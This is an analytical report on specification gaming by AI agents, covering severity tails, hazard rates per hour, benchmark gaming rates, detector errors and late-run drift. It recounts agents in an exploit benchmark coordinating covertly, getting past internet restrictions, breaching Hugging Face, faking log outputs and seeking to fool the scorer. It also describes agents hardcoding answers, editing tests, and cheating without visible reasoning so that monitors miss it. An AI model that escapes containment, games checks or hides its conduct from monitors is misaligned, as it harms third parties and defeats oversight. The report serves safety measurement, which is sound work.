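*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives a fuller derivation and finds that the average size of the largest event grows at the same rate, n^(1/α). This holds only when α is above 1, because the average severity is otherwise infinite.

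If gaming events occur at a constant rate, a week-long run has 28 times as many as a six-hour run. With a power-law tail and an α of 1.5, the largest event becomes about 9 times as severe (28^(1/1.5)). With an exponential tail, its severity increases by about 3.3 times the average severity (ln 28). The table compares the two tails when the average event has a severity of 1.

| Number of gaming events | Expected largest, exponential tail | Expected largest, power law with α = 1.5 |
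|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| 28 | 3.9 | 8.3 |
| 280 | 6.2 | 38 |

Even under this power law, most of the expected harm comes from events other than the worst one. The worst of 280 events accounts for about 14% of the expected total, and *Theory of Financial Risk* implies that it would typically be only about 1.6 times as severe as the second worst. The worst event accounts for most of the total only if the tail is much heavier, as with an α of 1.1, where its share is about 57%.

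### The Hugging Face incident

The main real-world example is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. Each agent had to use one specified flaw in a target program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. The agents were told that any other approach would fail. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, but it intended the agents to work separately and without open internet access.

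Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other, which supports the view that obstacles cause gaming.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) uses about 1,300 logs to reconstruct what happened. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other through an internal service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack, which began in earnest on 11 July and ended on 13 July. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly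 persistent, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data.

Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents seemed more interested in how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked than in the answers. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and for about 60 it seemed to be the main motive. About 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' logs. An AI system classified the agents, and the investigators didn't have time to check its classifications in detail. Early accounts had assumed that the agents wanted the answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were searching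 Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass the test. The attack counts as attempted gaming under either motive.

The attack gained the agents nothing. Most had already found the correct flag without using the specified flaw. They believed the scorer would check their logs and reject a flag found this way, so they kept looking for a way to fool it, but OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check the logs. An agent can therefore cause serious harm in pursuit of a shortcut that gains it nothing, so we can't assume that small rewards lead only to small incidents.

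The incident scores highest on reach, because it started with a test and ended inside another company. Much of the damage was reversible, since the companies could replace stolen passwords and rebuild servers. But the agents put some private data in public datasets, and nobody can be sure of recalling data once someone has copied it. OpenAI also shut down the research model and delayed other training. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. If she is right, the incident matters more as evidence about later events than for the damage it did.

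### Why a shared channel changes the calculation

The largest-event formula assumes that events are independent, but the agents in this incident influenced each other. About 20% of the agents on the message board were taking part in the attack before one agent had its first major success. After it shared the result, participation rose to more than 90% within hours.

Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 0.1% chance of finding a way into an outside system. If they work separately, one of them will succeed on average, and the chance that ten or more succeed is about 1 in 9 million. If they instead share a channel, and any success leads about 900 agents to join in, the chance of at least one success is still 63%, but the average number of agents involved rises from 1 to about 570. Testing one agent alone could accurately estimate its chance of success and still miss almost all of this risk.

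Sharing can also make the worst event more severe than any one agent could make it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached results that even a long-running agent probably couldn't have reached alone. When 700 agents join one attack, they don't produce 700 independent events, so putting 700 into the formula would overstate the number of chances for a worse event and ignore how much the agents achieved together.

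Agents can affect each other even when they run at different times. In AISI's 122 runs, later agents used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind. A company whose agents share a code repository or storage system should be cautious about treating their week-long runs as separate.

### How longer runs can make events worse

A longer run gives an agent more time to gain access. In the Hugging Face incident, agents found working login credentials on 10 July, ran their first commands on the company's servers on 11 July, and had administrator access to several of its systems on 12 July. If OpenAI had stopped every run on 10 July, the damage would have been much smaller. OpenAI also found that agents using more reasoning effort were more likely to join the message board, and that some turned to riskier methods as they continued. These findings come from one unusual test with many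 impossible tasks, so they don't show how quickly severity grows in ordinary work.

Longer runs also allow more work to depend on a false result. If an agent invents a measurement in the last hour of a project, someone may have to redo only an hour's work. If it does so on the first day of a week-long project, they may have to redo almost everything. Suppose that the hazard of gaming is constant at λ per hour, nobody notices the first shortcut until the end, and all later work depends on it. For a run of L hours,

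expected hours of work to redo = L − (1 − e^(−λL))/λ

If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of gaming its specification in any given hour, the chance that it does so at least once rises from 0.6% in a six-hour run to 15% in a week, about 26-fold. If all work after the first shortcut must be redone, the expected rework rises from about one minute to 13 hours, more than 700-fold. In real projects, some later work won't depend on the shortcut, and regular checks would limit the loss. If someone verified the work every six hours and corrected any problem, the expected loss would be about half an hour over the whole week.

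### Why nobody can yet estimate the tail

We don't know whether the severity of gaming follows a power law or, if it does, what α is. The forecast for the worst event depends heavily on both. With 28 times as many events, the worst would be about 3 times as severe if α is 3, and about 21 times as severe if α is 1.1. Trout and colleagues say only that losses from AI agents "could become" heavy-tailed.

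Existing incident databases can't settle the question. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which contained 1,498 incidents in June 2026 and rates their severity across ten kinds of harm. But the ratings are ordinal, so they rank incidents without measuring how much worse one is than another, and we can't calculate α from them. The incidents also cover AI systems of every kind, and most don't involve specification gaming.

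Reported incidents are also more severe than typical ones, because few people publicise a faked unit test. The 132 shipped shortcuts in SWE-Marathon are probably closer to ordinary gaming than the Hugging Face attack is. Selective reporting can make the tail look too heavy. Suppose the true α is 2, and an event's chance of becoming public rises with the square root of its severity. The reported events would then have an α of about 1.5, and we would expect the worst event to be 9 times as severe when there are 28 times as many events. The correct figure is about 5. Selective reporting could also hide part of the tail if companies conceal their worst incidents.

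If the worst event matters most, access limits are the best practical safeguard. An agent that can change only a disposable copy of a project can't do much damage outside it, however often it games the specification. In the power-law example, a hard limit that kept every event below ten times the original average severity would reduce the expected largest of 280 events from 38 times that average to just under 10 times. OpenAI also found in early experiments that the software and instructions it uses in its products could reduce its models' tendency to compromise outside systems on ExploitGym more than 100-fold. That would make severe events much rarer, but it wouldn't limit the damage from those that still occur.

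A cap works only if the agent can't get past it. OpenAI had restricted the agents' internet access to keep the test contained, but the agents got around the restriction. The incident is evidence that a single barrier may fail when many persistent agents look for ways through it. OpenAI had switched off several other limits, so the incident doesn't show that limits are useless. For ordinary week-long coding, strict limits on access probably make a disaster on this scale very unlikely. But an agent can still do harm within its permissions if people rely on a false result it produces.

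### What an incident record would need

To estimate the risk of extreme events, researchers would need records of ordinary events as well as disasters. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, OpenAI's staff saw an agent use a message board and gain forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led them to similar activity, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes both as signs the company missed. A record of such near misses could show how often small events precede large ones.

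For each event, the record would need to contain:

- its severity in units that researchers can compare, such as repair costs, hours of lost work or the number of systems affected, with separate entries for reach and reversibility;
- when in the run it happened, and how much later work depended on it;
- what the agent could access, and which safeguards were active;
- whether it had any contact with other runs, so that researchers can count a joint attack once;
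- how someone discovered it, and whether it would have met the usual threshold for reporting.

The record must also include the number and length of all runs, including those without an event. Without these, researchers could learn how severe a typical event is but not how often a severe one occurs. They also need logs that agents can't alter. In at least 96 of the logs from the Hugging Face incident, agents faked the results of some commands, mostly as small experiments.

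The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish many of these facts after serious incidents, and to determine whether the agent would have gone further under other conditions. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers build a shared database, and that governments require companies to disclose severe incidents but let them report others anonymously. Anonymous reporting would help most with small events, which companies have little reason to publicise.

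Such a record would have to be large. *The Effect of Limited Sample Sizes* (2016) cites a rule of thumb that a reliable estimate of a power law's exponent takes at least 50 observations. If the power law held only for events at least ten times worse than average, and these made up 1 in 164 events, researchers would need to record about 8,200 gaming events to find 50. At SWE-Marathon's shipped rate of 10.2%, and assuming one event per affected run, recording that many would take about 80,000 runs.

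## Published gaming rates adjusted for task length

Published figures for how often agents game their tasks run from 0% to 100%. The five views disagree partly because their supporters cite different ones. A "run" may be a 15-minute exercise in one study and a software project lasting most of a working day in another. If the hazard stays constant during a run, we can convert these figures to a common unit:

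hazard = −ln(1 − P) / length

Here P is the share of runs with at least one gaming event. The formula is the earlier one for the chance of at least one event, solved for the hazard. Dividing P by the task length gives nearly the same hazard when P is low but underestimates it when P is high. For example, if P is 60% over two hours, the formula gives a hazard of 0.46 per hour, while division gives 0.30.

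### What the published rates count

Among large studies, *BAITBENCH* reports the highest rate: agents gamed one of its three kinds of task 82.5% of the time. Seven agents built models to predict values in tables of synthetic data. In this kind of task, every row belongs to a group, such as one user or device, and each group has a hidden offset that can't be predicted from the other columns. The public test set contains the same groups as the training data, so an agent can raise its public score by looking up a group's average instead of relying on the real pattern. This fails on a hidden test set with new groups.

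Two language models judged every run, and over all three kinds, 57.1% of their judgements found gaming in the submitted solution. Each agent had a time budget, but the paper doesn't give its length for these runs. The hazard would be 0.85 per hour if the runs lasted one hour and about 0.08 if they lasted ten.

*BAITBENCH* also planted a shortcut in every task, so its rate shows how often agents take a shortcut that is certainly there. For ordinary work, we also need to know how often a shortcut exists:

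chance of gaming a task = chance that a shortcut exists × chance that the agent takes it

Desai and colleagues cite Terminal Wrench, a 2026 dataset by Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, for the finding that over 15% of tasks in five major benchmarks for command-line agents have a grader that an agent can game. If agents took those shortcuts as often as the ones in *BAITBENCH*, they would game about 9% of all tasks. This estimate is rough because some shortcuts are much harder to find than others. The dataset also holds 3,632 logs of exploits, but we can't calculate a gaming rate from them without knowing how many honest runs there were.

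AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, found that every model it analysed tried to cheat. The agents had to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system by exploiting security flaws, while staying within stated limits. AISI counted shortcuts that went outside the task's scope or broke its rules, so its figures mix gaming with rule-breaking. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates: 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

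GPT-5.4's rate looks almost identical to the 13.8% for attempts in SWE-Marathon, but AISI doesn't say how long its runs lasted. If the runs took half an hour, GPT-5.4's hazard was about 0.3 per hour, or twelve times SWE-Marathon's. If they took six hours, the two hazards were about equal.

A very high rate can be hard to convert even when we know the task length. METR reported in June 2025 that o3 gamed RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, a small replication on LessWrong, found gaming in all ten of o3's runs on one of these tasks. The formula gives an infinite hazard when P is 100%, but ten out of ten shows only that the true rate is probably above 69%, which means a cumulative hazard of at least 1.2 per run. The wording of a task can also change the rate a great deal. Clarifying the instructions didn't help, but an instruction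 more specific to the situation reduced the count to three out of ten.

Most of these studies count gaming whether or not it was rewarded. Cursor, which sells a coding agent, measured rewarded gaming and found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems. Because this is a share of successes, the share of all runs would be lower. If the agent had solved half of its tasks, about 32% of its runs would have contained rewarded gaming. Cursor competes with some of the companies whose models it tested, though it also reported that the score of its own model, Composer 2.5, fell the most on this benchmark when the test conditions became stricter.

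The most useful missing figure is FrontierSWE's gaming rate. Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub* says that agents worked on its tasks for 11 hours on average, longer than any run in SWE-Marathon. Desai and colleagues note that FrontierSWE documented attempts at cheating, but Epoch AI's description of the current version gives no gaming rate. If SWE-Marathon's hourly hazard applied to FrontierSWE, about 24% of 11-hour runs would contain an attempt. If the risk depends instead on the number of projects, the figure would stay near 14%.

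The table brings these figures together. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Test | Run length | Gaming counted | Shortcuts planted | Detection | Rate | Hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thaman, o3 | Up to 15 minutes | Attempted | No | Rules applied to logs | 11.8% | At least 0.50 |
| Thaman, all models | Up to 15 minutes | Attempted | No | Rules applied to logs | 6.5% | At least 0.27 |
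| Thaman, all models, hardened environment | Up to 15 minutes | Attempted | No | Rules applied to logs | 0.8% | At least 0.03 |
| SWE-Marathon (Desai and colleagues) | 6 hours assumed | Attempted | No | Language-model judge | 13.8% | 0.025 |
| SWE-Marathon (Desai and colleagues) | 6 hours assumed | Shipped | No | Language-model judge | 10.2% | 0.018 |
| *BAITBENCH*, seven agents | Not given | Shipped | Yes | Two language-model judges | 57.1% of judgements | — |
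| AISI, five models | Not given | Attempted, with rule-breaking | No | Language-model monitor | 7.8% to 14.1% | — |
| RE-Bench replication, o3 | — | — | No | Language-model judge | 10 of 10 runs | — |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.8 | — | Rewarded | No | Audit of solutions | 63% of successes | — |
| FrontierSWE (Prime Intellect) | 11 hours on average | — | No | — | — | — |
| Terminal Wrench | — | Graders open to gaming | No | — | Over 15% of tasks | — |

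### A twentyfold gap between o3 and SWE-Marathon

Only two of these tests allow an estimate per hour. Thaman found that o3 gamed 11.8% of the time with a limit of 15 minutes, so its hazard was

−ln(1 − 0.118) / 0.25 ≈ 0.50 per hour

The true figure would be higher if many runs finished early. For attempts in SWE-Marathon, assuming six-hour runs, it was

−ln(1 − 0.138) / 6 ≈ 0.025 per hour

On this measure, o3 gamed about twenty times as often, even though its rate per run was slightly lower. The gap would be sevenfold if the SWE-Marathon runs lasted two hours and 34-fold if they lasted ten.

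The hourly hazard derived from Thaman's data is also somewhat uncertain. The 11.8% appears to pool about 240 single steps with 35 chains of up to seven steps. If each step in a chain had its own 15-minute limit, the average limit would be about 21 minutes and o3's hazard could be as low as 0.36 per hour.

Most of the gap comes from dividing by task length. The two rates per run are close, but one set of runs is 24 times as long as the other. Suppose every task gives the agent exactly one chance to look for the answers, and it does so 12% of the time. The short tasks would then have a hazard of 0.51 per hour and the long ones 0.021, even though the agent behaves the same way in both. A company that applied the short-task hazard to a six-hour project would expect gaming in 95% of runs, when the true figure would be 12%.

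The gap also depends on the unit used to measure task length. Thaman's honest solutions took a median of 12 tool calls, while SWE-Marathon runs took a median of 2,347 steps. Dividing each gaming rate by the corresponding median gives about one event per 100 steps for o3 and one per 16,000 for SWE-Marathon, a 165-fold difference.

The comparison also sets one of the worst models in Thaman's test against an average of nine newer ones. Using Thaman's average over all models and tasks, which was 6.5%, reduces the gap to elevenfold. In his hardened environment the average was 0.8%, or about 0.03 per hour, close to SWE-Marathon's 0.025. This is arguably the fairer comparison, because SWE-Marathon also had strong defences. Before accepting a task, its designers had an agent search for ways to cheat and fixed any loopholes it found. The similarity could still be a coincidence, since the models differ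 and six hours is a guess.

Two models appear in both SWE-Marathon and AISI's tests, which makes the effect of the environment easier to see. GPT-5.5 attempted gaming 5.7 times as often as Claude Opus 4.7 in SWE-Marathon (28.5% against 5.0%), but only 1.25 times as often in AISI's tests. Run length alone probably can't explain the difference between these ratios, as long as both models ran for similar times within each test. The definitions of gaming and the agent software also differed between the tests. A company comparing the safety of two models should therefore test both on its own kind of work.

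Hourly rates are still useful for comparing runs of different lengths in the same environment. For comparisons across environments, the rate per task and the number of available shortcuts are usually more informative. We can't determine from any single rate in the table whether a long run is riskier per hour than a short one.

### Missed gaming and disagreement between judges

Every rate also depends on how well the detector works. If it catches a share s of the runs with gaming and wrongly flags a share f of the honest ones, then

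true rate = (M − f) / (s − f)

where M is the measured rate. For SWE-Marathon's 13.8%, the true rate would be about 19% if the judge caught 70% of gaming and flagged 1% of honest runs. It would be about 10% if the judge caught 90% and flagged 5%. These error rates are only illustrations.

Either correction would leave the pooled projection for a week above 95%. The judge's errors matter more for the safest models. Claude Opus 4.7 shipped a shortcut in one run out of 200, and a model that never gamed could get the same result if the judge wrongly flagged one honest run.

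A small audit can't rule out that many cases were missed. Besides checking flagged runs, Thaman read 50 runs that his rules had not flagged and found no gaming in them. With 95% confidence, this only limits missed gaming to about 6% of unflagged runs. Unflagged runs made up more than 90% of the total, so the true average rate could be above 11%, not 6.5%. To lower the limit to 0.5%, he would have had to read about 600 unflagged runs and find no gaming.

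Using two judges helps show where the definition is unclear. The judges in *BAITBENCH* agreed on 93.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.87 (kappa adjusts for chance agreement, so 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect). On tasks whose data contained no real pattern, kappa was only 0.52. One judge found gaming in 11.7% of those runs and the other in 21.0%, mainly because they disagreed about how much of a high score could be luck.

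The judges can agree and still be wrong. *BAITBENCH* also labelled some runs by hand, concentrating on difficult ones. Each judge matched the human label in 19 of 25 clear cases, and where the two judges agreed, they matched it in 18 of 23. These figures don't measure the judges' overall accuracy, because typical cases are easier, but they show that a second judge from another company is only a partial check. A third judge, from a model family that none of the agents belonged to, found gaming in 59.5% of runs, which suggests that the headline rate doesn't depend much on the choice of judge.

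The kind of evidence a detector examines may matter more. *EvilGenie* (2025) gave agents programming problems they could game by hardcoding the expected answers or editing the test files. It compared human review with three detection methods: a language-model judge, tests hidden from the agent, and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added very little. In the *BAITBENCH* tasks with no real pattern, both judges found gaming in 41 runs. All 41 verdicts relied on the record of what the agent had done rather than on code that visibly contained the exploit, so someone who read only the submitted code might have missed them all.

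Reading an agent's reasoning isn't enough to catch cheating either. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of exploits by models whose reasoning he could see. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of the cases where AISI caught it cheating, because the model controls when it reasons in writing. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases.

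A monitor that read only the reasoning could therefore greatly exaggerate the difference between the models. It would report at most 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a sixfold gap, while AISI's monitor, which also read the actions, reported 9.1% and 12.6%. Asking the model afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because AISI found that models often failed to mention their attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time.

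### How false alarms add up

A detector that works well on short runs can be almost useless on long ones. Suppose that it checks each hour of work separately and wrongly flags 1% of honest hours. In a one-hour run, the chance of a false alarm is 1%. In an honest week-long run it is

1 − 0.99^168 ≈ 82%

The errors may not be independent, so the real figure could be lower. A detector that mistakes one harmless habit of an agent for gaming might repeatedly flag the same few runs. But checking every action separately makes false alarms a bigger problem. If errors were independent and the false-alarm rate were 1 in 10,000 per action, 63% of honest runs with 10,000 actions would contain at least one false alarm.

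False alarms can also hide real differences between models. Claude Opus 4.7's shipped rate of 0.5% per six hours projects to about 13% over a week. If a judge reviewed the week in 28 blocks, caught 90% of the gaming and wrongly flagged 2% of honest blocks, it would flag about half of all runs. Most of the flagged runs would be honest, and counting them all as gaming would overestimate the risk almost fourfold.

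Developers could reduce this error by having a person, or a second judge with more evidence, check every flag. That removes false alarms but doesn't recover gaming the first judge missed. Judging a whole run only once would avoid the multiplication, but a judge reading a week of logs may overlook more. A developer should therefore measure a detector's errors on runs as long as the ones it will monitor.

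### What developers should report

Rates would be comparable if developers published, for each model and agent software:

- the number of runs, and how many contained at least one attempted, shipped and rewarded gaming event, counted separately;
- how long each run lasted in hours and steps, and when its first gaming event occurred;
- the kind of task, the instructions about shortcuts, whether the testers planted any, and what defences were in place;
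- the definition of gaming, with honest errors and plain rule-breaking listed separately;
- the method of detection, with an audit of both flagged and unflagged runs;
- any runs they left out, and any in which the agent did almost nothing.

Idle runs can lower a gaming rate considerably. Kimi K2.5 had one of the lowest rates in *BAITBENCH*, with gaming in 20.8% of judgements. But 99 of its 178 runs recorded no experiments, and the rate among the rest was 46.8%. The records don't show whether the agent had given up or its provider had returned an empty response.

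The time of the first event allows a better estimate than the conversion formula:

hazard = runs with a gaming event / total hours before the first event or the end of the run

Suppose 100 runs can each last up to six hours. In 60 of them the agent games after one hour and submits its work, and in the other 40 it works honestly until the end. The runs contain 300 hours without gaming, so the hazard is 60/300, or 0.20 per hour. The conversion formula would give 0.15 because it uses six hours as the length of every run.

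## Whether gaming becomes likelier late in a run

A rate for whole runs doesn't show when in the run the gaming happens. Three claims are easy to confuse: that bigger tasks contain more gaming, that later steps are riskier than earlier ones, and that a long context or many hours of work makes an agent more likely to game. Each could be true without the others. A big task could contain more gaming just because it has more obstacles, spread evenly from start to finish. Later steps could be riskier because the hardest work comes last, and an agent that had just started might be as likely to game on the same work.

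The weekly risk depends heavily on whether gaming becomes more likely late in a run. Suppose an agent meets one obstacle every six hours and has a 1% chance of gaming at each. The chance that it games at least once in a week is 25%. If the chance at each obstacle instead doubles with every tenfold increase in running time, from 1% at hour 1 to 2% at hour 10 and 4% at hour 100, the weekly chance is 65%. A company that tested its agent only in the first hour would measure a rate of about 1% per obstacle in both cases.

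### Bigger programs and hidden tests

The most detailed data on task size come from *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026), which asked coding agents to build 30 programs, from a reader for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). This is a different Zhao from the one who analysed METR's data.

The agents received a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. They never saw a second set, which combined the features as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that the program can join two tables and that it can group rows, while a hidden test would do both in one query. The specification requires these combinations, and a reference program passes both sets. The benchmark then measures

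gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but the gap grew with the size of the program. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 percentage points (28 in the abstract) for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The largest gap was 21 points for programs below 10,000 lines and 100 points for those above 25,000. Size is still a crude predictor, since the fit has an R² of only 0.21, where 1 would be perfect.

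These results compare tasks by size, not running time. A search for a solution typically finished in two to four hours, so an agent building the kernel didn't work 70 times as long as one building the JSON reader. It probably had much less time per line.

The visible tests also covered large programs more thinly:

| Reference program | Tasks | Average lines | Average visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
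|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10,000 lines | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 10 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 5 |
| Above 25,000 lines | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 1 |

Zhao and colleagues offer a related explanation for the growing gap: the number of ways features can interact grows much faster than the number of visible tests. A company that wrote tests in proportion to the size of its projects might therefore see the gap grow less.

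Comparing tasks of different sizes also can't show when in a run an agent games the specification, for the same reason Zhao gave about failures in METR's data.

### Gaming or ordinary bugs

A program can pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones either because the agent gamed the tests or because the program has bugs. Suppose that each pair of features works together correctly 95% of the time, independently of the other pairs. A hidden test that combines two features passes 95% of the time, but one that combines five features relies on ten pairs and passes about 60% of the time. A program that passes every visible test could therefore score about 40 points lower on hidden tests that combine five features, without any gaming.

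The researchers' inspection suggests that bugs explain most of the gap. They sorted programs into genuine solutions, programs whose features didn't work together, programs that missed unusual cases, and deliberate exploits, which were rare. For one database program, the agent wrote separate code for each feature. The program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, and the researchers don't consider this a deliberate exploit. They break down these categories by agent and by model strength but not by program size, so we can't tell whether deliberate exploits become more common as programs grow.

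A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision gives a rough baseline for the gap between visible and hidden test scores. Its developers had not used SpecBench's tests but a different set. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, and nearly all of this 14.5-point gap came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. Agents working alone on the same task with one of the search methods had a median gap of 55 points. Gaming could explain some of the difference, but so could worse engineering.

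Stronger models had smaller gaps, which also fits the bug explanation, because models that program better make fewer mistakes. Thaman's results for successive models showed that gaming doesn't reliably fall with ability.

Some of the gap may still be gaming. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9. The agents could apparently do this work but didn't until a test required it, though they may have overlooked the requirement. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, which looks more like inability. SpecBench is therefore good evidence that passing visible tests is a less reliable sign that a program works when the program is larger, but much weaker evidence that agents game larger tasks more often.

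### What happens over more steps

SpecBench also tracked how the gap changed over repeated attempts. An outer program asked the agent to write or improve the code, scored the result on the visible tests, and chose which version to develop next. The agent had up to 10 minutes per request, or 20 for compilers. The typical gap stayed above zero as this search continued, and the gaps in the worst runs often widened. The typical gap grew late in the search with two of the three search methods and stayed flatter with the third.

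One run shows how a search can favour gaming without the agent becoming more inclined to it. At an earlier step, OpenAI's Codex wrote a real C compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. In another version, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it for its higher score. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of producing such a table, and the search always kept the highest score, the chance of ending with one would be about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after 100.

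An earlier study by the same team seems to show a sharper rise. Across 43 tasks, three models tried to speed up code for graphics processors. The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the code ran faster in isolation but didn't speed up the training of a full AI model. The rate of reward hacking rose from 26.4% after ten steps to 57.8% after 100.

But these figures are cumulative, so they can rise even if the hazard falls. At a constant hazard, 26.4% after ten steps would become 95% after 100. If we treat the figures as shares of runs with a first event, the hazard was about 3.1% per step over the first ten steps and 0.6% per step after that. If we instead use the study's overall rate of 78.5% for agents without any intervention as the final figure, the later hazard would be 1.4% per step, still less than half the earlier one.

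This calculation is approximate. A genuine improvement can remove a task from the count, and the risk per step may appear to fall because hacks appeared first in the riskiest tasks. Some of the cases may also be honest optimisations that made no difference in practice. Still, the study does not support the idea that the risk per step rises.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* offers a fairer comparison because every game in its ten-game runs was the same kind of task. Agents often played several games before their first hack, but this alone doesn't show that the chance of a first hack rose during the run. If that chance were 20% in every game, about half of all runs would still have no hack in the first three games. The paper plots when the first hacks occurred, but with only 20 runs per model, the curve is imprecise.

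### Repetition and falling success

Agents do behave differently in some long runs. In SWE-Marathon, Desai and colleagues found agents making the same tool call many times in a row, in one case 877 times. On three of the five main agent programs, success fell steadily as these streaks got longer:

| Agent software | Success with the shortest streaks | Success with the longest streaks |
|---|---|---|
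| Claude Code | 41.9% | 3.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.7% | 0% |
| Kimi CLI | 10.3% | 0% |

Repetition may be a symptom of failure rather than its cause, because an agent that is stuck has more reason to try the same thing again. Using more tokens was less strongly associated with failure. Among runs of the same task ranked by token use, the lowest fifth succeeded 11.3% of the time and the highest fifth 8.3%.

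None of this measures gaming, which need not rise when success falls. Success on Claude Code fell steeply with repetition, but Desai and colleagues found no gaming in the failures they classified for Claude Opus 4.7 on that software. Repetition could still make gaming more likely if repeated failure puts pressure on the agent. To find out, someone would have to check whether exploits follow these streaks of failure, which the released logs would allow.

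### When instructions lose their force

An agent might also game late in a run because it no longer follows the rules it received at the start. Instructions affect gaming. In another experiment in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, all five models hacked less when the prompt told them to follow the rules, and less again when it explicitly banned hacking, though some hacking remained. If such a ban affects the agent less as the run goes on, the hazard should rise.

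*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested whether models keep following instructions as conversations lengthen. Twelve models worked through a scripted debugging session with eight formatting rules. Three were requirements, such as including an incident number in every response, and five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the models had to write a long report that tested all eight rules.

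Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It included the required incident number every time. Gamage argues that this could mislead companies, because they can easily see that an agent still meets its requirements but may miss that it has started breaking prohibitions.

The decline was much less widespread than these figures suggest. At turn 25, Mistral Large 3 still obeyed three of the other four prohibitions at least 87% of the time, and Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules at any point. In the basic version of the test, the share of trials with at least one broken rule rose between turns 5 and 25 for seven models, fell for three and stayed the same for two.

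It is also unclear whether length itself caused the decline. The amount of text predicted failures better than the number of turns did. But when Gamage replaced descriptions of cloud-computing tools with neutral text of similar length, the neutral text produced only 38% of the effect in one model and none in the other. A model could also see its own earlier violations, and may have copied them rather than forgotten its instructions. The conversations reached only about 35,000 tokens, whereas agents in SWE-Marathon had context windows of roughly 200,000 to a million.

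Other studies also suggest that what a context contains matters at least as much as its length. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found that one model never broke a rule that stayed visible in a 5,900-token context, but often broke it once a summary omitted it. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent agents running a simulated hedge fund kept trying to maximise profits even under pressure to do otherwise, but often abandoned that goal when given the history of a weaker agent that had already abandoned it.

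The setting in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) is closer to ordinary agent work. Coding agents broke their instructions more often as they took more steps, but this effect was much less consistent than the effect of adversarial pressure to favour a competing value, such as security over convenience.

These studies show that agents sometimes stop following instructions, which makes gaming late in a run plausible. They don't measure gaming itself, because breaking a formatting rule or changing goals is not the same as taking a shortcut to satisfy a test.

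### What else changes during a run

A clear rise in gaming late in ordinary runs could have causes other than length. Agents often do the easy parts of a project first, and the final steps can be a different kind of work, like the fifth step in Thaman's chains, which the agent couldn't check for itself. An agent also learns more about its environment as it works, so it may know of more shortcuts on the fifth day than on the first.

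Deadlines could have a similar effect. Bouke points out that an agent that knows its budget may act differently as the budget runs out, so a hazard measured under one limit may not apply under another. A shortcut in the tenth hour of a ten-hour run might therefore be weak evidence about the tenth hour of a week-long one. Deadlines can't easily explain late gaming in SWE-Marathon, because its agents didn't know their time limits. Some evidence also suggests that pressure alone has little effect, though it comes from a threat rather than a deadline. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, telling models that they would be replaced if they lost made only a marginal difference, and Claude and Gemini hacked less.

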